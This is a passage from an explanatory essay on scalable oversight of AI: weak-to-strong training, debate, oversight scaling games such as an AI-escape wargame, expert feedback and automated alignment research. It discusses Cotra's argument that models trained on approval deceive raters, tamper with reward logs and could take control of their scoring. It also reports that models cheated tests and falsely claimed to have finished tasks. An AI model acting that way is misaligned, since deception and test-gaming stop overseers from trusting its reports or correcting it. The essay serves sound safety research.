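The ChatGPT result matters most for RLHF because it concerns training a reward model, where the method recovered the least. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy rose and then fell as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about five more points of the gap, but finding the peak required the correct answers. Those answers were also human ratings, so even a PGR of 1 would have meant only that the student predicted raters'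 choices as well as a model trained on those choices. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to models beyond human ability.

Theoretical work has since supported some of these findings. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors that depend on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is, and warns against training too long on weak labels.

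In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents search for better training methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers first spent seven days on four promising methods, using a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student, and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Claude agents then worked a combined 800 hours over five more days and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, take this as a sign that automating such research is already practical. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains vanished in production. The agents had access to an evaluation server, so they may have found methods that suited one dataset and one pair of models.

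### Weak judges of debates

The debate study with model judges covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides. The four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In three of the tasks, the debaters could see an article that the judge could not.

On those three tasks, every judge except Gemma did better after a debate than when answering alone, but all four did best when they could read the article. This fits the experiments with human judges, in which debate helped most when the judge lacked access to a text. It also means that developers should show raters the source when they can.

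The text-only tasks without a hidden article, such as mathematics and graduate science, are closer to the case of a rater who lacks knowledge. On these tasks, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate (p = 0.037), Gemma less accurate, and no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It also lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging arguments from a model as capable as itself. A judge may therefore need to be weaker than the debaters to learn anything from them, but strong enough to follow their arguments. The evidence for this is weak, because only one of the four judges improved, and only modestly.

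When a single adviser chose which side to argue, its wrong answers convinced the judges about as easily as its right ones. Adding an opposing debater reduced this problem. Stronger debaters raised the judges' accuracy slightly, but longer debates didn't help, and neither did having the debaters submit the most persuasive of four drafts. Nobody trained the debaters to win, and training might change how they argue. The judges had no training either, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* suggests they might do better with practice at judging debates.

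### How success changes with the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game that the overseer or the overseen model wins. Each model played both roles against a range of others and received a separate Elo score, the rating system used in chess, for each role. The scores predict the result:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_overseen − E_overseer) / 400))

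This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, on which a deficit of 400 points gives the overseer a 9% chance.

The researchers then compared each model's score in a game with its general ability, which they measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. Those ratings depend partly on what low-context raters like. The resulting curve rises in a straight line between two flat stretches. It is flat at the low end because a model too weak to understand the game gains nothing from being slightly more capable, and flat at the high end because a model that already plays perfectly can't score any higher.

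| Game | What the overseer tries to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly working against the group | Helps both sides, the overseer more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Helps both sides, the overseen model more | 10.0% |
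| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Helps the overseer, hardly the other side | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is far higher than the others, but it is barely better than chance because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the code game, more capable models produced more faults that worked, but those faults were no harder to spot. That is mildly encouraging, though the faults were simpler than real ones.

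The estimates at 400 points are extrapolations, because the strongest model in the study was 274 points above the weakest. The researchers also assumed that the rising lines would not level off. All the models in the study are now well behind the leading models.

### Whether to proceed in small steps

One proposal for supervising a much stronger model is to work up to it in steps. People or a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger model, which then oversees a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but more of them are needed.

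Suppose the final model is 800 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's score in either role. The formula then gives these chances of overall success:

| Overseer's advantage against an equally capable model | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 points | 24% | 58% | 68% |
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

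In the first row, the game favours the overseer, so a small step is nearly safe and four small steps are better than one large jump. In the second row, the overseer loses at least half the time even against a model no stronger than itself, so dividing the jump into steps only adds more chances to fail.

In Mafia, debate and the wargame, where greater ability helps the overseer more, the estimated best number of steps grew with the gap in ability. In the code game, two steps were best for middling gaps and one for large gaps. Even with the best number of steps, success generally fell as the final model became stronger. Engels and colleagues treat the steps as independent, although a mistake at one step could make the next more likely to fail.

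Burns and colleagues trained models of intermediate size and used each to label examples for the next larger one. This helped substantially on chess puzzles, a little on the language tasks and not at all on training ChatGPT's reward model. Small steps in model size may therefore be of little use on that last task, which is the one most like ordinary rating.

### Making scarce expert comments go further

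Sometimes an expert can judge the work perfectly well but has no time to judge enough of it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, looked for ways to train on far fewer expert judgments. Their basic method repeats four steps:

1. Train the policy against a proxy grader, which is a model about as capable as the policy.
2. Stop when the expert's scores show that the policy has started to overoptimise.
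3. Collect new written comments from the expert on the policy's latest outputs.
4. Update the proxy grader with those comments and resume training.

The simulations used two tasks without clear right answers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for research on AI alignment. Stronger Claude models stood in for the expert.

The performance gap is the difference between how the policy performed before training and how it performed after training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgments. Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's comments recovered about 80% of that gap for Qwen3-8B with up to 20 times fewer judgments, and all of it for Haiku 4.5 with 10 times fewer. These versions updated the proxy at fixed intervals rather than when signs of overoptimisation appeared.

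The saving could be large with human experts. If each comment took 20 minutes and experts earned $105 an hour, the average for Mercor's recruits, 100,000 comments would cost $3.5 million and 5,000 would cost $175,000.

The expert's written comments were essential. When a proxy was trained only on the expert's numerical scores, the policy began to exploit it fewer than 200 training steps after each update. A proxy trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. The grader can learn what to look for in other stories from a comment that one story's ending contradicts its opening, but not from a score of 62.

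Changing the grader's instructions was less effective than fine-tuning the grader. Rubrics based on the expert's judgments recovered about 35% of the gap for both models, with 50 times fewer judgments for Qwen3-8B and 30 times fewer for Haiku 4.5. But an unimproved proxy grader recovered 8% for Qwen3-8B and 39% for Haiku 4.5, so the rubrics helped only Qwen3-8B. Revising the rubric after the first round brought little further gain for either model, which is discouraging for developers who hope to keep fixing a rubric as a model learns to exploit it.

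Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. More importantly, their expert was more capable than the policy, as a doctor may be when rating medical answers from today's models. The study therefore tests how far good supervision can be extended, not whether anyone can supervise a more capable model. A method that recovers the whole gap does as well as training on the expert's own scores, which may contain mistakes.

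### Whether weak models err like people

Weak models are better stand-ins for human raters than random noise in one respect. Their mistakes depend on the question, so copies of the same model would tend to get the same items wrong, as people with a shared misconception do.

Weak models may make different mistakes from human raters, since the AI models in Shi and colleagues' study shared more errors with each other than with people. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate helped people but not weaker AI models, so results from simulated judges may understate how much debate can help human raters.

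Experiments that train on a weak model's labels may overestimate how well human feedback would scale. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their weak supervisor's mistakes, perhaps because a small model's errors are hard for a larger one to predict. Human errors may be much easier to predict, since language models learn from so much human writing. A future model could become very good at giving the answer a person would approve, whether or not it is right. In early tests, Burns and colleagues found that students did worse when the supervisor's errors were easier to imitate, although rewarding students for confidence in their own answers could still help.

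Their strong students may also have needed only a hint, because human writing already contains good answers to many of the test questions. Future models may lack this advantage on questions that people can't answer. However, Burns and colleagues found that a strong image model could outperform a weaker supervisor even though its earlier training included no labels, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend entirely on this advantage.

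One proposed check on whether weak models can stand in for human raters is to have primary school children supervise the strongest available models. The children's mistakes would at least be human, and adults could still grade the results.

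## Arguments over whether better ratings change the underlying problem

Researchers who study expert raters, AI assistants and debate mostly measure whether ratings become more accurate. But a developer could make ratings much more accurate and still be training a model to win approval. The best-known argument that such training is dangerous is Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022).

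### Cotra's argument

Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people, and then practises a wide range of tasks for reward. People judge what it did and how the work turned out, though they sometimes use an automatic score, such as the result of a game. Developers already used all these methods in 2022, so Cotra calls them the baseline. She assumes that the baseline is enough to produce a model that could transform science, that Magma builds the most powerful model it can, and that it takes only basic safety precautions. She argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if all three assumptions hold, but she doesn't predict that they will.

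A model capable of original science could also work out how people train and score it. Cotra compares Alex, her hypothetical model, to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect grading, and expects Alex to understand its own situation in more detail than the student understands theirs.

Training rewards whatever the raters approve of. Cotra argues that because people make systematic errors of judgment, a model can in many situations get a higher reward by deceiving them than by being honest. A model that deceives raters only in those situations will outscore one that is always honest. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game". The deception can be mild, such as telling a rater what they want to hear or putting most of the effort into the parts of a task that are easy to check.

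In her view, correcting known errors doesn't remove this incentive, because the reward still depends on approval. If Magma hires more thoughtful raters, Alex does best by pleasing them. If Magma punishes every lie it discovers, Alex does best by telling only lies that Magma won't discover. Consistent honesty could at most earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if Alex never met a case in which it could tell that deception would earn more.

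A model that learns to get high scores by whatever means work does limited harm in the laboratory, and Cotra points out that students, employees and politicians behave similarly. She is more worried about what happens once Magma, the hypothetical company in her scenario, has released many copies of its model Alex, which do research faster than people can follow. People would then have less control over the scores, and such a model might get the highest scores by taking control of the scoring.

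Some readers doubted that the baseline could produce such a model. One machine-learning researcher put the chance at about zero, because research projects are long, give little feedback along the way and are hard for people to judge. If so, poor ratings would limit models' abilities before the models became dangerous. This objection looks weaker than it did in 2022, because agents have now done all the engineering for research papers. However, people who knew the subject rejected those papers.

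### Why this is more than the claim that errors persist

Raters will always make some mistakes, and these are a concern because a model in training changes in response to its ratings. Cotra argues that training will reinforce behavior that exploits the remaining mistakes. She also argues that a capable model may learn to pursue approval, or some other goal that approval serves, in situations its developers never tested.

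Experiments support the claim about exploitation. But the small model in Wen and colleagues' study learned to fool the students by trial and error, which required no knowledge of them. Similarly, nothing OpenAI reported suggests that the flattering version of GPT-4o had a plan. Neither case shows whether a more capable model would pursue approval as a goal, let alone seize control to get it.

One critic of Cotra's essay argued that a model would first learn habits such as doing what people want, which earn nearly all the reward. By the time it understood how people scored it, there would be little pressure to replace those habits. Cotra replied that in almost any complicated task a model could do slightly better by thinking about the reward and being a little less than forthright, so the pressure would continue throughout training. They disagreed about whether such small advantages are enough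 to change what a model pursues, and neither had measurements that could settle the question.

In the essay's *Appendices*, Cotra describes evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, such as recognising red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it would do something else, such as approach purple objects. If they could do this repeatedly in different settings, she would take more seriously the idea that training favours honesty even when deception gets more reward. She thought experiments on the models of 2022 could provide little direct evidence about this, because those models didn't understand their situation well enough to play the training game.

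The *Appendices* also describe a risk that better judgment from raters would do little to reduce. A reward is a number on a computer, so a model might alter the logs before raters saw them, or change the rating website so that a thumbs-down counted as a thumbs-up. Cotra considers such tampering more speculative than flattery, partly because people would punish it severely if they found out. Good computer security would help prevent it.

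### Who has the final say

Cotra considers a scheme in which 3rd graders talk to Alex while 6th graders score its honesty, then 6th graders talk to it while 9th graders score it, and so on. Alex might learn always to be honest, because the scorers always know more than the people it is talking to. But a model that understood the scheme would realise that the scorers could never be better informed than the best-informed people Magma could hire, and it could act throughout as if those people were scoring it. Cotra compares them to the most brilliant scholars of the Catholic Church in the 1400s. If those scholars had scored every answer, complete honesty would still not have earned the most reward, because they shared mistakes that nobody better informed was there to correct.

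Magma could also require Alex to justify its answers. Cotra expects this to work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can settle a question with little effort. In economics, policy and parts of biology, the evidence is much more open to interpretation, and people often find bad arguments convincing. Raters may also be wrong about what makes an argument good, just as medieval scholars might have trusted a papal declaration over an observation.

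Raters with different politics and knowledge could cancel out some of each other's errors, and a model that couldn't tell who would judge it might be more careful. But flattery works on nearly everyone, and a capable model could often guess the rater from small cues. Cotra thinks variety could make the problem worse, because training with many kinds of rater gives a model more practice at working out what each one rewards.

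Her argument covers only the baseline, not advanced forms of debate or other methods in which AI systems help people supervise so well that a model can't reliably deceive them. In 2022 she saw no strong evidence that such methods were feasible, but she thought the remaining risks would be different if they were. Her argument assumes that a model can sometimes benefit from deceiving its raters, and she doesn't claim that ratings can never be good enough to prevent this.

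### Two remedies in the worked example

In the earlier example of overoptimisation, raters accept 90% of correct answers, 95% of convincing wrong ones and 12% of plainly wrong ones. Suppose one developer exposes half of the convincing wrong answers, so that raters treat them as plainly wrong. Another developer can't fully expose any of them but makes raters a little more suspicious, so they accept 85% instead of 95%.

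| Remedy | Raters judge rightly before training | Convincing wrong answers at β = 0.1 | At β = 0.02 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 10% | 45% | 91% |
| Half as many convincing wrong answers | 88% | 5% | 29% | 83% |
| Raters accept them 85% of the time | 86% | 4% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

Halving the number of convincing wrong answers improves the raters' measured accuracy more but does much less good, because raters still prefer the remaining ones to correct answers and training still favours them. A smaller β means harder training. If the developer lowers β from 0.01 to about 0.0088 after the halving, convincing wrong answers again make up 91% of the output. To keep them to 10% of the output at β = 0.01, the developer would have to cut their starting share from 4% to about one answer in 2,200.

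When the raters are more suspicious, their accuracy barely changes, and they still accept most convincing wrong answers. But they now accept correct answers more often, so harder training removes the wrong answers. No one can tell from accuracy alone which kind of improvement a developer has made.

Better ratings therefore solve the problem in this example if no wrong answer the model can produce scores higher than a correct one. This condition is hard to check. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is of a fourth type that is wrong but that raters accept 97% of the time. A reviewer who examined 250 answers before training would have a 97.5% chance of seeing none of this type. Even with the more suspicious raters, such answers would make up about 15% of the output at β = 0.01 and over 99% at β = 0.005.

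Whether raters would prefer some wrong answer to the right one depends on the task. This is hard to imagine for a question about the capital of France, but a capable model could probably find many such answers when asked for a twenty-year plan to reform a pension system.

### Assistants that improve along with the models

A developer can use each new model to build an assistant for raters, so that the help they get improves as the models they evaluate become more capable.

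But the assistant has to improve quickly enough to keep wrong answers from outscoring right ones, and a general gain in ability doesn't guarantee this. In one of Engels and colleagues' games, greater ability helped the overseen model more than the overseer. An assistant built from the same model as the policy may also miss the policy's mistakes.

An AI assistant that helps raters also has to be trained. CriticGPT learned from contractors' approval, which was reasonably safe because the programs it criticised had known bugs. If nobody knows what is wrong with a piece of work, a critic can also earn approval by raising a convincing false objection or overlooking a flaw that raters wouldn't have noticed.

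Cotra adds that it may be much easier for a model to acquire knowledge than to explain it to people. An assistant that relies only on what raters can confirm might therefore lag well behind the policy. Developers who insisted on such explanations could get a less capable model, so they would be under pressure to relax that requirement.

### A few very careful labels

Developers could also collect fewer judgments and take much more care over each. At $2,000 each, 1,000 judgments would cost $2 million, and each would pay for about 19 hours of work at the average rate for Mercor's experts. A hundred skilled employees who spent five days on each judgment could finish 1,000 in 50 working days. One suggestion is to train a reward model on hundreds of thousands of quick ratings, then use the careful judgments to teach it how a careful judgment would differ from a quick one.

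Careful labeling by experts would remove many mistakes that come from haste. It is harder to get the model to apply the same standard to questions that people can't settle even with great care. Suppose experts spend five days on each of 1,000 labels and get them all right. A model could fit those labels by learning to say what is true, or by learning to say what the experts would conclude. These differ only where the experts would be wrong, and the labels include no such cases. Encouragingly, strong models have often outperformed the weak labels they learned from, but the improvement was smallest when they had to predict people's choices between chatbot replies.

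*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, describes the same difficulty in AI safety research. Developers might want a model that can design an experiment to reveal whether another model is honest. They can't easily score such designs, so they might train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that the skill carries over. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the model could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments. Developers can't measure how well the skill carries over unless they can already judge the designs. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions: a theory good enough to predict what a model will learn from its training, and better methods of judging the hard task itself, which again raises the problem of what raters are able to judge.

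### Stopping before training finds the errors

In the worked example, a developer who stops at β = 0.1 gets a model that is right 90% of the time, without any improvement in the ratings. If the most misleading answers are rare, it takes a lot of optimisation to make them common, and a cautious developer might stop before that happens.

To know when to stop optimizing, the developer needs some measure of the true reward. Experts can provide one on tasks they can judge, as Ye and Benton's simulated expert did. On tasks that nobody can judge, the developer would have to choose a stopping point by analogy with easier tasks.

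A stopping point that was safe for one model may also be too late for the next. Suppose a more capable model makes convincing errors in 20% of its answers before training and plain errors in another 20%. At β = 0.1, about 35% of its answers would be wrong but convincing after training, compared with 10% in the original example.

Developers also optimise in ways that β doesn't measure. They try several versions of a model and release the one that does best in trials. If they choose partly on users' approval, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, they select further for approval.

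### Rewards that don't come from raters

Automatic checks avoid raters' errors on tasks where somebody can write a good check. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with clear standards of success, such as proving a theorem, "crisp", and tasks without them "fuzzy". Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise. For example, people recognise a bus in a photograph, though nobody can write an exact rule for what one looks like. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which people's judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future model.

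Some people expect models that practise a growing range of checkable tasks to also become good at tasks that can't be checked, and cite the improvement in models' writing as evidence. Bowkis and colleagues instead attribute that improvement to human feedback, which could train writing directly because people judge it fairly well.

Models also learn to exploit automatic checks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, because cheating is the only way to pass, but a check that accepts the cheating would still reward it.

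Some questions about AI models are dangerous to test directly. An engineer can run a new chip to see whether it is faster, but nobody can safely give a model the opportunity to seize control to see whether it would. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note first written for colleagues at AISI, suggests that a lack of safe feedback from outcomes could make alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) harder to automate than research that makes AI more capable.

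### What debate theory promises

Debate is the most ambitious reply to Cotra, because in theory it lets a judge decide questions far beyond their ability. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,024 facts, one of which is false, and the judge has no time to check them all. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can say which half of the facts contains it, then which half of those, and so on. After ten steps only one fact is left, and the judge checks it.

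In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to analyze how much debate could help a limited judge. With two perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations could correctly decide any question in a large class called PSPACE. This class includes the question of who would win certain board games if both sides played perfectly. The result assumes that the honest debater can always find the mistake in the opponent's argument, and that the judge correctly answers the small question left at the end of the debate.

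An honest debater may know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the false step. For example, a dishonest debater could present an argument with 100 plausible steps, one of which is false. If the honest debater has to attack a single step and can only guess, they will pick the false one 1% of the time. The dishonest debater may not know where the mistake is either. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In the *Appendices*, Cotra wrote that the only systematic experiment on debate she knew of at the time used human debaters and found that dishonest ones often had a winning strategy.

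Prover-estimator debate, a method proposed in 2025, changes what the honest side has to do. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and a second model, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover can then dispute one of these probabilities, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the 100-step argument, an estimator who knows that one step is wrong but not which one can give every step a 99% chance of being right. If it treats the steps as independent, the chance that they are all right is

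0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. A prover who doesn't know which step is wrong gains nothing on average by disputing an estimate, because 99% is a fair estimate for a step picked at random.

The method can penalize honest provers for making long arguments. If the estimator slightly doubts every step of a sound 100-step argument, the argument's probability also falls to 37%. The method's guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, where small changes in the estimates barely change the conclusion. For example, suppose an argument has five independent lines of evidence, each 90% reliable, and needs any three to hold. If the estimator lowers each to 89%, the chance that at least three hold falls only from 99.1% to 98.9%. Whether most important questions have stable arguments is unknown.

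### Allowing for a small share of human errors

A person still answers the last small question and may be systematically wrong about it. In 2025, researchers at AISI looked for a form of debate that could tolerate such errors. They assumed that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones.

In the researchers' version of debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may overrule people's answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total. If ε is 1% and there are 10,000 possible questions, he can overrule 100 answers. Alice loses if her case depends on a single human judgment, because Bob will overrule it. If she can win no matter which answers Bob overrules, her case holds even if people are wrong about any 100 of the questions. The guarantee assumes debaters with unlimited ability,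 and the researchers were less sure what would happen with realistic debaters.

The fraction of questions people get wrong depends on which questions developers count. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they ordinarily face, but trained debaters might lead them to strange questions, nearly all from that 1%. Developers could instead measure the fraction among questions that arise in real debates, which they can observe, but they would then have to assume that people are nearly always right about those questions, however strange.

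A reader of the proposal objected that nobody can measure ε on questions whose answers are unknown. The reply was that people can sometimes get better answers with larger teams, more expertise and more time, and that comparing these with ordinary answers roughly indicates the error rate. This works only where the better-resourced answers are reliable. Where they aren't, developers could raise ε until debates stopped producing useful results and then lower it a little. According to the same reply, this isn't ideal, because it sets ε by whether debates still produce useful results rather than by how often people are wrong.

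The reader also suspected that Alice would often lose even when she was right. The answers relevant to a question may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, in which case Bob could overrule all of them. A debate that allows for more error can establish fewer true statements.

### When the raters are researchers

Bowkis and colleagues apply the worry about approval to a plan for using AI agents in alignment research. Under the plan, each generation of agents helps people study the next, and the work ends in an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that this estimate could look convincing and still be badly wrong, even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

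The people who judge research by AI agents are specialists, but they become low-context raters when the work is too long, too unfamiliar or too difficult to check. Training on their approval removes only the kinds of mistake they notice. Human researchers also want approval from their peers, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that training optimises agents for approval more strongly. A paper by an agent could therefore contain more undetected errors than an equally convincing paper by a person.

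There may be some of these errors that no person would think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who knew to look would spot this at once. Agents can also produce research much faster than people, which leaves less time to review each paper.

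Reviewers could also underestimate the risk if papers share an assumption, even if each paper is sound on its own. Suppose they start with even odds that a model is scheming, and ten papers each report a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, a risk of about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, which has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a scheming model would get reassuring results as often as an honest one if it is wrong. The risk is then about 17%, and more papers based on that assumption would hardly reduce it. These numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues describe the same situation and point out that agents trained on the same data may share assumptions nobody has noticed.

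Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current forms of debate can deal with this. Debate breaks a question into smaller ones, and most versions assume that a person can answer each correctly and that the answers combine in a simple way. In a safety assessment, some of the smaller questions still require judgment, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about an ordinary one. The answers are also probabilities that depend on one another. Breaking up the question still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, which Bowkis and colleagues consider an open question for alignment research.

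### Responses to the AISI paper

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, was already more hopeful about part of the problem, because much alignment research consists of experiments that look like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science corrects its mistakes over time, and give the example of physicists who believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. But a wrong safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone noticed the mistake. Carlsmith's optimism therefore seems most justified for experiments that others can repeat before the developer has to act on the results, and least justified for the final decision to release.

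A commenter on the forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* expected people to discount AI research rather than be misled by it. They would notice some bad papers, infer that there were others, and trust all of them less. Millions of papers by agents might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of papers by humans. Discounting the research this way makes overconfidence less likely but loses much of the benefit of automation. It also leaves people closer to what they believed before, which is safe only if they were already cautious.

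Another commenter compared correlated evidence to the pricing of complex loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated the links between loans using data from years when house prices only rose. Their models fitted those years well but failed together when prices fell. The commenter doubted that a better way of combining the same evidence would have helped, because nobody had a reason to question the assumptions behind it. On this view, better ratings of individual papers would miss the most serious errors, and developers would also need outsiders who approach the question differently.

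A commenter who tests physical systems that run on AI thought Bowkis and colleagues had overstated how much can't be supervised. Engineers in that field list the situations a system might meet, measure how many their tests cover, and keep searching for situations they missed. This replaces one overall judgment with many smaller ones that people can check. Once someone finds a failure, an automatic test can usually look for it from then on. The commenter conceded that the list is never complete and that the method doesn't solve the problem of correlated evidence. It also works least well on a system that behaves differently because it is being tested.
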